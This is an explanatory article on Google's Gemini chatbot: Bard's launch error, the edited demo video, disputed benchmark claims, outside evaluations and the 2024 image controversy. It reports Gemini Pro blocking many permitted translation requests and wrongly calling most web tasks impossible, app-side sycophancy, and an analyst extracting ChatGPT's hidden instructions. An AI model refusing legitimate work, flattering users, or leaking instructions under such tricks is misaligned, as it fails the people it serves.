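# Google Gemini's early failures and the dispute over how good its later versions are

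## What Gemini is and how chatbots are compared

Gemini is Google's name for both a family of large language models and a chatbot that runs on them. Large language models are programs that learn from huge amounts of text and other data to produce answers. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, develops the models. Google opened the chatbot to the public as Bard on 21 March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and renamed it Gemini on 8 February 2024.

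Google's chatbot first became known for public mistakes: a false claim in an advertisement, a demonstration video that Google had edited, and historically inaccurate pictures of people. Starting in 2025, Google's models led several rankings. They fell in the rankings in mid-2026, then led one again late that year. Throughout this period, many users still called Gemini unreliable. The rankings and the complaints can both be accurate, because they often concern different things called Gemini.

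### Names and versions

Google named its models "Gemini" before it gave its chatbot the same name. It announced the first Gemini models on 6 December 2023 and put a tuned version of the middle one, Gemini Pro, into the chatbot, which kept the name Bard for another two months. So a complaint about Bard from January 2024 may concern a Gemini model, while one from spring 2023 concerns an older model, LaMDA or its successor, PaLM 2.

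Up to 2026 most model names combined a generation number with a size. Ultra and Pro were the large models, Flash and Flash-Lite the faster and cheaper ones, and Nano ran on phones. With the fourth generation Google switched to chemical elements. Leaving aside image generators and the smallest models, the main versions are these:

| Date | Version | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March 2023 | Bard | The chatbot, open to a waiting list in the US and UK; ran on LaMDA, then PaLM 2 |
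| 6 December 2023 | Gemini 1.0 | First models under the name: Nano, Pro and Ultra (Ultra arrived on 8 February 2024) |
| 15 February 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Could take in about an hour of video or 30,000 lines of code at once |
| 11 December 2024 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Google's first model for what it called the "agentic era", in which models carry out tasks of many steps |
| 25 March 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | First "thinking" model, which works through steps before answering |
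| 18 November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | A newly trained model, in the app and in Google Search from the first day |
| 17 December 2025 | Gemini 3 Flash | Faster relative of 3 Pro; became the app's default |
| 19 February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Upgrade with stronger reasoning |
| 19 May 2026 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Fast model that opened the 3.5 series |
| 21 July to 2 September 2026 | Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash | Three further updates of the fast model |
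| 13 October 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon | First of the fourth generation; selected testers had it from 30 September |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Flagship, based on Argon |
| 12 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Fast, cheaper model for everyday tasks |
| 18 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Neon | Middle model for coding and analysis |

A flagship is the strongest general model a company offers at a given time. Carbon became Google's flagship when Google's Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced its release to developers, companies, scientists and consumers in *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*. *Introducing Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) calls Hydrogen the "daily driver", and *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) presents Neon as a less expensive model for complex coding and analysis. Google says Neon runs at three times Carbon's speed for roughly 60% of the cost, according to *Google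 Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (Free Press Journal, 2026).

### Model, assistant and harness

A model takes in a question and returns an answer. The assistant people open on their phones combines a model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools. Developers can bypass the assistant and send questions to the model through an API (application programming interface), a connection for other programs. For longer jobs they use a harness, the software that gives a model tools, files and instructions and runs it through a task. Gemini CLI, a harness Google released in June 2025, lets a Gemini model write code and do other work from a computer's command line. If two companies' models write code in different harnesses, the results partly reflect the harnesses.

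These routes reach very different audiences. In November 2025, Pichai reported in *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3* that the Gemini app had more than 650 million monthly users, AI Overviews (the AI summaries in Google Search) had 2 billion, and 13 million developers had built something with Google's models. These figures are no guide to quality, especially since Google can place its assistant on Android phones and in its own search engine.

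The model an app user gets also depends on what they pay. According to Google's *Changes to Gemini model access and limits*, personal accounts without a subscription have had only Flash-Lite since 9 October 2026. The AI Plus plan adds Flash, and the Pro model requires AI Pro or AI Ultra. Free users also lost the option to choose a model manually at that time, as Li (2026) reported in *Free Gemini users now on ‘Auto’ models as app adds thinking levels*. In mid-November, the app's automatic selection began sending some free users' prompts to Hydrogen, according to *谷歌发布Gemini 4 Hydrogen* (2026) from the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网). A bad answer that a free user got in late October is therefore little evidence of Argon's quality.

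A chatbot's answers can depend on its tools as well as its model. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and co-founder of OpenAI, tried Gemini 3 early and could not get it to accept that the year was 2025. Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025* explains that the model's training data stopped in 2024. When Karpathy offered news articles as proof, the model replied that they were fabricated. BusinessGhana's *Gemini 3 refused to believe it was 2025 and hilarity ensued* quotes the reason he eventually found: "I forgot to turn on the ‘Google Search’ tool." With search on, the same model accepted the date.

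That is one anecdote with an obvious cause. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between model and app more carefully. Between March and May 2026, the Stanford researchers sent identical questions from nine benchmarks (fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule) to the APIs and ordinary chat pages of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They asked each question five times, always in a fresh window with memory and personalisation off, and submitted the app and API versions within seconds of each other.

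Gemini 3 Flash in its "Fast" setting scored an average of 4.3 percentage points lower in the app than through the API across the nine benchmarks. The drop was 19 points on the benchmark for sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whoever is asking, which means the model was more sycophantic in the app. This benchmark pairs a post in which someone asks whether they behaved badly with a rewritten version that reverses the moral situation, and counts how often the model sides with the poster both times.

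It is harder to say why the app did worse. Wang and colleagues added the hidden instructions that people have extracted from the chatbots to their API questions, but this only reduced the average size of the gap from 6.5 points to 6.4 for the five systems where such texts were available. Changing the settings that control randomness and reasoning did not explain the gap either. They could not confirm that the app and the API were running exactly the same version of a model. The Gemini app also has no switch to turn off web search, so they could only ask it not to search. Some mixture of instructions, filters and tools seems the most likely explanation, but it remains possible that the app runs a slightly different model.

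All seven systems that Wang and colleagues tested, not just Gemini, scored lower in the app, by between 1.9 points (Gemini 3 Flash in its "Thinking" setting) and 4.6 points (GPT 5.4 Thinking). They decline to rank the companies because the accounts they used had different kinds of subscription. *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of AI product recommendations, found a similar split between app and API in shopping advice. Given the same question, Gemini's app and API shared on average 14.8% of the websites they drew on, and in 43.4% of cases they shared none.

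### Four kinds of evidence

Claims about Gemini's quality rest on benchmarks that Google runs, tests that outsiders run, votes, or somebody's experience of using it.

The first comparisons come from the maker, which runs benchmarks and publishes the scores when it releases a model, usually beside those of rivals. Opinion starts to form before most people have tried the model. Goldman (2025) reported in *Google releases its heavily hyped Gemini 3 AI in a sweeping rollout* that developers on X were jubilant when the model card of Gemini 3 Pro (the document that describes a model and its results) leaked on the morning of the release. Such scores are useful for checking whether a new version beats the last one on the same tasks, but the maker chooses which benchmarks to show and at what settings. Google gives Hydrogen 51 points on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of several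 benchmarks, at the default level of thinking, and 54 at the maximum. Argon has 50, and 凤凰网 rightly cautions that this does not make Hydrogen the better model for every task. Scores can also rise more than usefulness does, either because test questions leak into training data or because a company tunes a model to the test, which users call "benchmaxxing".

Tests by outsiders remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Universities, testing firms and journalists can pick questions that a maker would rather avoid, and they can test the app itself. But they cannot see inside it, and they are slow. By early September 2026, the month the Stanford results appeared, Google had released four Flash models newer than the one in the study. Many outside tests also go through the API, so their rankings may not hold in the app. Wang and colleagues compared the order of the seven systems on each benchmark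 and found an average correlation of 0.52 between API and app, where 1 would mean the same order. The correlation was only 0.11 on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam with scores from about 92% to 96%, but 0.96 on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual reliability with scores from about 12% to 63%. A lead of a point or two near the top of a table is therefore weak evidence about the apps, but a lead of forty points probably holds there too.

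LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, ranks models by visitors' votes. A visitor types a question, sees answers from two unnamed models, and picks the better one. Visitors can ask whatever they like, so the questions are more varied than an exam's, and hiding the names keeps a brand's reputation from influencing the vote. Google's image model "Nano Banana" got its nickname from the codename under which it appeared on the site in August 2025, two weeks before Google released it. The votes measure preference, so a voter who does not know the right answer may well choose a wrong one that is more confident or better formatted. People who enjoy comparing chatbots also may not want the same things as people who use one at work.

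Reports by users and reviewers are the messiest evidence but sometimes the most useful, because they reveal failures that nobody had thought to test for and concern the product people actually have. A single screenshot can prove that a failure happened but not how often it happens, and people post bizarre answers far more readily than adequate ones. Screenshots also usually don't show which model answered, on which plan or with which tools. Karpathy could trace his problem to a switch, but most people can't identify the cause of theirs. In *¿Gemini te va peor?*, Sanz (2026) told Spanish readers in October that they were not imagining it if Gemini seemed worse, since the free plan had just lost the better models. These users were right that the assistant had got worse, but they could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the models themselves had.

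### Three complaints

People who call Gemini bad may mean that it states falsehoods, that it behaves offensively or refuses reasonable requests, or that it is weaker than a rival, and each complaint needs its own evidence.

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. Checking one against the facts is simple in principle, but judging how serious the problem is takes many questions and a decision about how to treat the ones the model declines to answer. A model that always guesses will get more questions right than one that declines when unsure, but also more wrong. A model can therefore lead a ranking of overall ability and still have a high hallucination rate.

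How often a chatbot gives offensive answers or refuses requests depends largely on what the company wants it to do and how well its training, instructions and filters achieve that. A filter strict enough to stop every offensive answer will probably block some harmless requests too. Making the model more capable does not settle which answers it should block, and people with different politics will disagree about that.

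Any claim that Gemini is weaker than ChatGPT or Claude applies only to particular versions, on a particular date, doing a particular kind of work. An embarrassing answer from Gemini does not establish that Gemini is weaker unless someone has put the same question to the rival, and people often skip that step. The pictures Gemini generated in February 2024 were historically inaccurate and offended many who saw them. Commentators soon treated them as a sign that Google was losing to OpenAI, but the pictures alone were not enough to show that.

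## 2023: Bard's launch error, the edited video and the first claim to beat GPT-4

### The chatbot Google kept to itself

Google had a chatbot well before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started it as a side project. By 2020 it was called Meena and had a research paper, and after Noam Shazeer joined the team it became LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications). Shazeer had helped develop the transformer, the design used by ChatGPT and most other large language models. Fox Business' *How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, a Wall Street Journal article from March 2023, describes how the two men pushed for access for outside researchers and later for a public demonstration. Executives turned them down, at least once because the program fell short of Google's standards for safety and fairness. Both men left in late 2021 and founded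 the company behind Character.AI.

Google let the public see LaMDA only under controlled conditions. In May 2021 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, played two prerecorded conversations at the company's annual conference. LaMDA answered as the dwarf planet Pluto in one and as a paper aeroplane in the other. In August 2022 Google put LaMDA into an app called AI Test Kitchen, where people could try a few structured scenarios but not chat freely, according to Gizmodo's *Why Google Isn’t Rushing Forward With AI Chatbots*.

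ChatGPT appeared on 30 November 2022, and within weeks Google employees were asking at a staff meeting whether the company was losing its edge. Jeff Dean, the head of AI, told them that Google ran much more "reputational risk" than a small startup if it gave people wrong information, CNBC reported. People who had used tools built on LaMDA told the Journal that the tools sometimes recommended restaurants that did not exist. Dean and Pichai worried that people who noticed false answers from Google's chatbot would also trust its search results less.

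Google also had a financial reason to wait. In December 2022, Grant and Metz wrote in The New York Times that advertising had brought in more than 80% of Google's revenue the year before, and that a chatbot that answers a question in full leaves people little reason to click on an advert. The threat to advertising and the risk of false answers were both reasons to wait, so the delay alone doesn't show which mattered more to Google.

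Pichai has stuck to the first explanation. In autumn 2025 he said that Google would probably have launched a chatbot a few months later anyway, but that it wasn't yet good enough for people to accept it from Google (Fortune, 2025). He made the same point about LaMDA in The Free Press Journal's *Google Created ChatGPT-Like Tech First But Held Back, Says Sundar Pichai* (2026). He has an obvious interest in describing a missed chance as a choice. Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who later ran Microsoft's AI business, remembers mostly frustration. He said on a podcast that LaMDA was "ChatGPT before ChatGPT", according to ITPro, but even he recalls that many colleagues were sceptical or worried about safety. Given Bard's mistakes in its first months, I think the sceptics had a point.

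Google abandoned this caution after ChatGPT's success. Management declared a "code red" in December, and Grant and Metz found that Google had reassigned people from research, Trust and Safety and other departments to help build AI products before its conference in May. A company presentation that The New York Times reviewed in January 2023 described a "Green Lane" for getting products through fairness and ethics reviews faster. It also proposed to "recalibrate" how much risk Google would accept when releasing AI.

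### The telescope advertisement

Pichai announced Bard on Monday 6 February 2023, the day before Microsoft was due to show a version of its Bing search engine that used OpenAI's technology. Pichai (2023) wrote in *An important next step on our AI journey* that only "trusted testers" would get Bard at first, with a public release in the coming weeks. Bard would run on a small version of LaMDA, which needed less computing power and so could serve more people. Google promised in the same post that testing would hold Bard's answers to "a high bar for quality, safety and groundedness in real-world information".

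One of the uses Pichai suggested was explaining the James Webb Space Telescope's discoveries to a nine-year-old. Google advertised this on Twitter with a short animation in which Bard lists several discoveries, including that Webb took the very first pictures of a planet outside the solar system. The European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope actually took the first such pictures in 2004, long before Webb's launch. The mistake may have come from NASA's announcement in September 2022 of Webb's own first direct image of such a planet. A program that predicts likely words could easily turn that into a claim that the image was the first ever taken.

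Reuters broke the news on Wednesday 8 February in *Google AI chatbot Bard offers inaccurate information in company ad* (Coulter, 2023). The telescope claim was in the Twitter advertisement, which had more than a million views by the time Reuters wrote about the shares. Google livestreamed a presentation from Paris shortly after the news broke, and many retellings wrongly place Bard's mistake there. The confusion began that day, when Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, spoke of Google posting a wrong answer "during their demo". Anybody at Google could have caught the error with a Google search. Sissie Hsiao, the executive in charge of Bard, later called it "an innocent mistake", according to Quartz.

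Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell by as much as 9% that day and closed about 8% down, cutting its market value by roughly $100 billion. I doubt that Bard's wrong answer explains most of the fall, although that became the standard account. Investors already knew that chatbots give false answers, because ChatGPT had been doing so in public for ten weeks, and Bard was a free experiment that hardly anyone could use yet.

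Investors had also learned other things in the previous two days. Microsoft had shown a Bing with ChatGPT functions that it had already released to the public. At its Paris event, Google gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of search. The company said it had originally planned the event to present regional search features. Reuters' *Alphabet shares dive after Google AI chatbot Bard flubs answer in ad* (2023) mentions both the error and the disappointing event in its first sentence, and reports that Alphabet's shares had gained 15% since the start of the year before they fell. Microsoft's shares rose about 3% the same day. If investors had concluded from Bard's answer that chatbots were too unreliable for search, Microsoft's shares should have fallen too, since it had just put one into its search engine. Investors seem more likely to have been betting that Google was falling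 behind.

The error may still have mattered as a sign of haste. Luria thought Google had been scrambling to catch up, so it rushed the announcement and got an answer wrong. On this view, the mistake about the telescope mattered little in itself but made the larger worry believable. The first report of the error and the Paris event came so close together that I don't see how anyone could tell how much of the $100 billion loss to attribute to each. King Lip, an investment strategist whose firm owned shares in both companies, told Reuters that the concerns about Alphabet might be overblown because Bing was still far behind Google in search.

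Microsoft's demonstration had errors too, but the reaction was much milder. On 13 February Dmitri Brereton, an engineer who writes about search engines, checked Bing's answers in the recording from the week before. Asked to summarise the clothing company Gap's quarterly results, Bing had given an operating margin of 5.9%. The figure in Gap's report was 4.6%, or 3.9% after adjustment, and 5.9% appeared nowhere in the document. I think this was worse than Bard's mistake about astronomy, because Bing had the correct number in the text it was summarising and someone might act on a wrong financial figure.

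Microsoft's shares did not then fall by 8%, as Alphabet's had. This was partly because the favourable stories about the new Bing were already a week old. An invented margin is also harder to spot and less fun to retell than a false claim about a famous telescope. Dean had predicted something like this. People expected right answers from Google, while Bing was a distant second in search and had little to lose. Soon users were also reporting disturbing conversations with Bing's chatbot, and Microsoft limited the length of chats. The two demonstrations give no reason to think that Google's LaMDA was less truthful than OpenAI's model, though none of this shows that it was as good.

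### Objections inside, mixed reviews outside

Google employees called the announcement "rushed" and "botched" on Memegen, an internal message board. In mid-February Pichai asked staff to spend two to four hours each testing Bard, and Prabhakar Raghavan, the head of search, asked them to correct its wrong answers. According to Mollman (2023), employees questioned Pichai and Bard's product lead, Jack Krawczyk, about the plan for AI and search at a staff meeting on 2 March.

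The most serious objections became public only after the launch. Bloomberg reported in April that one tester had called Bard a "pathological liar" in an internal message, and that others had complained of dangerous advice about landing a plane and scuba diving. Members of Google's responsible-AI team had concluded in a risk assessment that Bard was not ready. Bloomberg reported that Jen Gennai, who led the company's AI governance, overruled them. Gennai disputed this, saying she had added to the list of risks and passed the analysis to senior leaders, who decided that a limited, experimental launch with safeguards and disclaimers was acceptable.

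The two versions differ less than they seem to, because in both, Google's reviewers found serious problems and more senior people launched Bard anyway. The leaders seem to have lowered the standard, so that Bard only had to be reliable enough for something Google called an experiment, rather than for a Google product. That may be a reasonable standard for a free chatbot with a warning on it, but it is very different from Dean's position three months earlier, and people who saw Google's name on the page could easily miss the distinction.

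The label was prominent when Bard opened to people in the United States and Britain on 21 March. Google's *Try Bard and share your feedback* shows Bard giving an incorrect scientific name for the ZZ plant in a list of easy indoor plants. Including this mistake was probably wise after Bard's error about the telescope. Bard offered several drafts of an answer and a "Google it" button for checking claims with a search.

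Bard came out at a bad time, one week after OpenAI released GPT-4, so reviewers were comparing a small version of LaMDA with the strongest model yet on sale. Sabrina Ortiz of ZDNET judged ChatGPT and Bing more capable overall. At The Verge, David Pierce found Bard's answers dull and sometimes wrong, but his colleague James Vincent noticed that it was faster than ChatGPT and Bing. Cade Metz of The New York Times thought it more cautious than ChatGPT. Other reviewers also found it cautious and didn't always mean it as praise. A chatbot that avoids controversial subjects will embarrass its maker less often, but it will also be less useful and interesting.

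Bard did better than ChatGPT in one test that spring. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, gave it 100 false stories that were already circulating and asked it to write about each. Bard produced misinformation on 76 and debunked or avoided the rest. In the same exercise earlier that year, the GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT had produced misinformation on 80, and GPT-4 on all 100. The gap between Bard and GPT-4 is too large to be chance, though the gap between Bard and GPT-3.5 could easily be.

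NewsGuard tested whether a chatbot would write something false when asked to. The telescope error was a different kind of failure, because Bard gave a false answer to an honest question. GPT-4 may have done badly on the test partly because it was better at following instructions, including bad ones. The test is therefore good evidence that Bard was harder to use for propaganda than GPT-4, but weak evidence that its ordinary answers were more accurate. Even so, the result counts against the idea that Bard was simply the worse product.

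Google acknowledged that the accuracy problem was unsolved. In April Pichai told *60 Minutes* that nobody in the field had fixed hallucination and that every model had it (Murray, 2023). In July the head of Google's British business said that people should not rely on Bard for accurate information (Prakash, 2023). Google had moved Bard from LaMDA to the newer PaLM 2 in May, but for the rest of the year its hopes of catching OpenAI rested on Gemini.

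### The "hands-on" video

When Google announced Gemini on 6 December 2023, it published a six-minute video called *Hands-on with Gemini*. In the video, a person at a table draws a duck, moves cups around and makes gestures, while a voice immediately comments on it. Gemini appears to be watching live video and holding a spoken conversation about it. Millions of people watched the video within days, and many found it the most impressive part of the launch.

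The conversation in the video never took place. Google's team had filmed the footage, taken still frames from it and given these to the model with written prompts. The model replied in text. Someone then read a shortened version of the exchange aloud over the film. Google confirmed to Parmy Olson, a Bloomberg columnist, that it had used still images and text, and she published the story the day after the launch.

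Google had disclosed some of this, but in different places. The video's opening caption mentioned showing the model "a series of images". Its YouTube description said Google had reduced the delay and shortened the answers. Only a separate article on Google's developer blog, published the same day, laid out the actual images and prompts. A viewer could work out what had happened by reading all of it, but would probably get the wrong idea from the video alone.

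The article for developers also shows that the editing changed more than the speed. In the video, a hand silently forms a fist, a flat palm and two fingers, and the voice says this is rock, paper, scissors. The team had actually shown the model all three gestures together, asked what the person was doing and hinted that it was a game. In another scene, the person asks whether drawings of the Sun, Saturn and Earth are in the right order. The written prompt also told the model to consider their distance from the Sun. Devin Coldewey of TechCrunch collected these differences and called the demonstration faked.

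Oriol Vinyals, one of Gemini's technical leads, defended the video. He wrote that the prompts and outputs were real, only shortened for brevity, and that the video showed what people might one day build with Gemini and was meant to inspire developers. That is a fair defence of the answers, and recognising rock, paper, scissors from three photographs was an achievement in 2023. But if shortening a prompt removes a hint, the task on screen is harder than the one the model solved. The video is no evidence that Gemini could recognise a game without help, from moving pictures and in real time.

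Nobody at Google caught the chatbot's mistake in the telescope advertisement, but the company chose what to leave out of the video. I think that makes the video more relevant for judging Google's later claims, although it drew no comparable reaction on the stock market.

### Ninety per cent on MMLU

At the launch, Google also claimed for the first time to have beaten GPT-4. *Gemini* (2023), the technical report by Google's Gemini Team, announced that Gemini Ultra, the largest model, had the best result so far on 30 of 32 benchmarks. The most famous of them was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions with four options each, in 57 subjects from law to biology. Ultra scored 90.0%. MMLU's makers had estimated that human experts would score 89.8%, so Google could call Ultra the first model to reach that level. GPT-4 scored 87.3% under the same conditions.

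In another line of the same table, GPT-4 leads by 86.4% to 83.7%. Both comparisons are genuine, but they differ in how the model arrives at its answer.

The lower scores come from the "five-shot" procedure. The model sees five questions with their correct answers, which show it the format, and then picks a letter to answer a new question. It gets one attempt, with no written working. Most developers reported MMLU scores this way at the time, which made it easy to compare models.

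The higher scores depend on "chain of thought", where the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. A model chooses words with some randomness, so it can reach different answers on different attempts. Google had each model write 32 chains for every question. If enough of them agreed, the most common answer became the model's answer. Otherwise, Google discarded the chains and used the single answer that the model rated most likely without written reasoning. Google set the threshold for each model using a separate set of practice questions.

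Suppose the threshold is 60%. If 22 of the 32 chains end in B, that is 69%, and the answer is B. If only 14 end in B, the vote doesn't count, and the model's direct answer stands even if it is C. Google called the method "uncertainty-routed chain-of-thought" and introduced it in this report. An appendix gives the results for the separate steps, which are more informative than the headline:

| How the model answered | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 |
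|---|---|---|
| Five examples, one answer | 83.7% | 86.4% (published figure) |
| Most likely answer, no written reasoning | 84.0% | 84.2% |
| Plain vote among 32 chains | 85.0% | 87.3% |
| Vote among 32 chains, with the direct answer as a fallback | 90.0% | 87.3% |

Ultra is ahead in only one row. Writing out its reasoning and voting raised its score by one point over answering directly, and the fallback added another five. GPT-4 gained about three points from the vote and nothing from the fallback. The likely reason is that Ultra's chains of reasoning often led it away from an answer it would otherwise have got right, and that disagreement among them was a good sign of this. If, for illustration, a quarter of the questions fell below the threshold, Ultra's direct answers to those questions would have to be right 20 percentage points more often than its votes to produce the fallback's gain.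 GPT-4's votes evidently did not have this weakness.

There is a reasonable case for Google's headline. Google tested both models the same way, with a threshold tuned to each. If the aim is to measure how much a model knows, a procedure that elicits more correct answers is arguably better, and there is no special reason to treat the five-shot result as the true score. Google also published the less favourable numbers in the same table.

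I find the case against this procedure stronger. Google invented it, and it is the only one of the four in the table that puts Google's model first. It also differs greatly from how people used chatbots in 2023. They got one answer, and generating 32 chains of reasoning per question would have taken many times as much computation. The choice of procedure also determined which model came first. MMLU's test set has 14,042 questions. With the fallback, Ultra leads GPT-4 by about 390 of them and human experts by about 34, while with five examples GPT-4 leads Ultra by about 380.

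Google also sometimes compared scores obtained by different procedures. The text of the *Gemini* report compares Ultra's 90.0% with a previous best of 86.4%, which is GPT-4's score with five examples. Google's public launch page made the same comparison, naming the two procedures in small print. This makes a lead of 2.7 points look like 3.6. The report also puts Ultra more than five points ahead of the previous best model on MMMU, a test of university-level questions about images, but that compares a vote among 32 of Ultra's answers per question (62.4%) with a single answer from GPT-4 (56.8%). With one answer each, Ultra led by 59.4% to 56.8%.

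That smaller lead does look real, and Gemini's results with images were probably Google's strongest evidence. The leads on text were often tiny, such as 53.2% against 52.9% on competition mathematics and 83.6% against 83.1% on a collection of hard reasoning tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Ultra scored 87.8% to GPT-4's 95.3%. When Google's researchers trained Ultra for a hundred extra steps on web pages connected to that benchmark's training questions, its score rose to 96.0%. They concluded that such scores depend on what is in the training data, and called for better tests. Google could fairly have said that Ultra was about level with GPT-4 on text and somewhat ahead on images. That would have drawn less attention, but it would have been a respectable result for a company that had launched Bard nine months earlier.

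### Outsiders test Gemini Pro

In December 2023 nobody outside Google could check the claim that Gemini Ultra beat GPT-4, because Ultra was not yet available. Bard ran on the middle model, Gemini Pro, which Google presented as better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT. Outsiders could test this second claim, and *An In-depth Look at Gemini's Language Abilities* (Akter, Yu et al., 2023) did so within three weeks of the launch.

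The group, mostly from Carnegie Mellon University, sent the same prompts to Gemini Pro, GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Mixtral, a model whose weights anyone could download. They used ten collections of tasks and published their code and the models' answers. They asked the Gemini team for advice and adopted its prompts in some cases, where these improved the results of all the models. They also switched off Gemini's adjustable safety filters, so that refusals would not count as ignorance. These are some of their results, in per cent except for translation, where the score measures overlap with a human translation:

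| Task | Gemini Pro | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, five examples | 65.2 | 67.8 | 80.5 |
| Hard reasoning tasks (BIG-Bench Hard) | 67.5 | 71.0 | 83.9 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 76.4 | 78.0 | 92.7 |
| Writing short programs (HumanEval) | 59.8 | 74.4 | 76.8 |
| Tasks on websites (WebArena) | 7.1 | 8.9 | 14.9 |
| Translation, languages Gemini mostly answered | 53.3 | 52.4 | 54.0 |
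| Translation, all 20 languages | 21.7 | 40.0 | 48.2 |

Gemini Pro scored slightly below GPT-3.5 Turbo on the English tasks, clearly below it in programming, and far below GPT-4 Turbo on nearly everything. A paying ChatGPT user therefore had a much better model than a Bard user, however well Ultra might perform.

On MMLU, Gemini Pro picked the last option, D, far too often. Akter and colleagues suspected that Google had not trained it much on multiple-choice questions. If so, part of its deficit reflects exam technique more than knowledge. Gemini Pro also had trouble keeping track of changes. In one puzzle, three friends make three book swaps, two people at a time. Gemini Pro got the second swap wrong and concluded that Bob had *Lolita*, when he should have had *Frankenstein*.

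Gemini Pro stopped too early on the website tasks. When the instructions mentioned that a task might be impossible, it labeled more than 80% of the tasks impossible, compared with 48% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, though only 4.4% actually were.

Gemini Pro also blocked more than half of the translation requests in 12 of the 20 languages, among them Tamil, Georgian and Irish, even with the adjustable filters off. This blocking accounts for the gap between the last two rows of the table. In five of the other eight languages, Gemini Pro beat both OpenAI models. With the filters on, it answered only 28% of MMLU's questions about human sexuality. A user who met one of these refusals could reasonably call Gemini useless for the task, but the refusal was not evidence of how well the model could translate.

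These results contradict Google's own. In the *Gemini* report, Pro beats GPT-3.5 on MMLU with five examples, by 71.8% to 70%, and on HumanEval, by 67.7% to 48.1%. Akter and colleagues suspected that their scores for Gemini Pro were lower because they used different prompts. Prompts are unlikely to explain all of the reversal on HumanEval, where GPT-3.5 scored 74.4% in their tests, up from 48.1% in Google's report. OpenAI had updated GPT-3.5 several times during 2023, and Google's figure probably described an older version. If so, Google's comparison could mislead readers about which model was better at the time, even if both scores were accurate.

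In response to the study, a Google spokesperson told VentureBeat that Google's technical report showed Pro outperforming GPT-3.5 and Ultra outperforming every existing model, and pointed to the report's warning about contaminated benchmarks. The reply did not address the study's new measurements, which anyone could rerun from the published code. The study did acknowledge limits. All the models were sensitive to the wording of prompts, the GPT models perhaps a little less so, and repeated sampling of the kind Google used might have changed the results considerably. The study also tested only text, not the images and video on which Google's case was strongest. Google released Ultra, the model it said had beaten GPT-4, to the public on 8 February 2024, two months after making the claim.

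## February 2024: the historically wrong pictures of people

Google added image generation to its chatbot a week before it released Ultra. Google's *Bard’s latest updates* announced on 1 February 2024 that users in most countries could generate pictures for free from English descriptions, using the Imagen 2 model. Google said it had safeguards against violent, offensive and sexually explicit content, and filters to block pictures of named individuals. The chatbot, soon renamed Gemini, drew Nazi-era German soldiers as Black and Asian and turned down requests for pictures of white people. Three weeks after the announcement, Google stopped it from generating pictures of people.

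### From the first complaints to the pause

The complaint that spread began in the week of 19 February, when a former Google employee posted on X the pictures Gemini had given him for requests such as "a Swedish woman" and "an American woman". Nearly all of them showed women of colour. He wrote that it was "embarrassingly hard to get Google Gemini to acknowledge that white people exist". Right-wing accounts repeated the complaint and moved on to historical figures, where the pictures were plainly wrong. Users posted pictures of a Black Founding Father, and of popes, Vikings and a medieval British king who were not white.

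The Associated Press could not verify which prompts had produced the circulating pictures. But Robertson described her own tests for The Verge on 21 February in *Google apologizes for ‘missing the mark’ after Gemini generated racially diverse Nazis*. On a desktop computer, Gemini refused to show her German soldiers of the Nazi period. A colleague using the mobile app asked for a German soldier from 1943 and got what looked like a white man, a Black man and an Asian woman. A request for a US senator from the 1800s returned what appeared to be three women of colour and an Asian American man, although no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Yet the results for "the Founding Fathers" were almost exclusively white, and her results for "an American woman" included two women who looked white. The failure was real but inconsistent, perhaps partly because Google was already making changes that day.

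Separately, Gemini fulfilled the request "Generate a glamour shot of a [ethnicity or nationality] couple" for Chinese, Jewish and South African couples but refused it for white ones, according to Engadget's *Google explains why Gemini's image generation feature overcorrected for diversity*.

In its first statement, on Wednesday 21 February, Google admitted inaccuracies in "some historical image generation depictions" but defended showing a wide range of people in general. Krawczyk, the product lead, wrote that Google would keep doing this for open-ended requests, such as a person walking a dog, and adjust it for historical ones. That evening Elon Musk, who owns X and the AI company xAI, posted a cartoon of AI progress forking into two paths, with xAI's logo beside the path to "Maximum truth-seeking" and the logos of OpenAI and Gemini beside the path to "Woke Racist". On Thursday 22 February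 Google paused all pictures of people and promised an improved version "soon" (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). Raghavan, the head of search, published an apology and an explanation the next day.

### How a request for a senator goes wrong

An image model learns from huge numbers of captioned pictures and draws whatever best fits the prompt. If most of the pictures captioned "chief executive" show white men, the model will mostly draw white men when asked for a chief executive. Robertson cites a 2023 Washington Post investigation in which the prompt "a productive person" produced only images of white people, nearly all of them men, while "a person at social services" produced images of people who looked like people of colour.

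A developer can counter this by tuning the model, which means training it further until it produces more varied people by itself. A cheaper method is to leave the model alone and change the prompts it receives. OpenAI began doing this with DALL-E, its image generator, in July 2022, secretly adding words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts. Maginative's *Why Google is Pausing Gemini's Ability to Generate Images* quotes OpenAI's description of the rule, which applied when a prompt described a person without specifying race or gender, like "firefighter". In 2024, ChatGPT's hidden instructions still included a similar rule that people of one occupation should not all share a gender or race, as Semafor reported after an analyst tricked the chatbot into revealing them.

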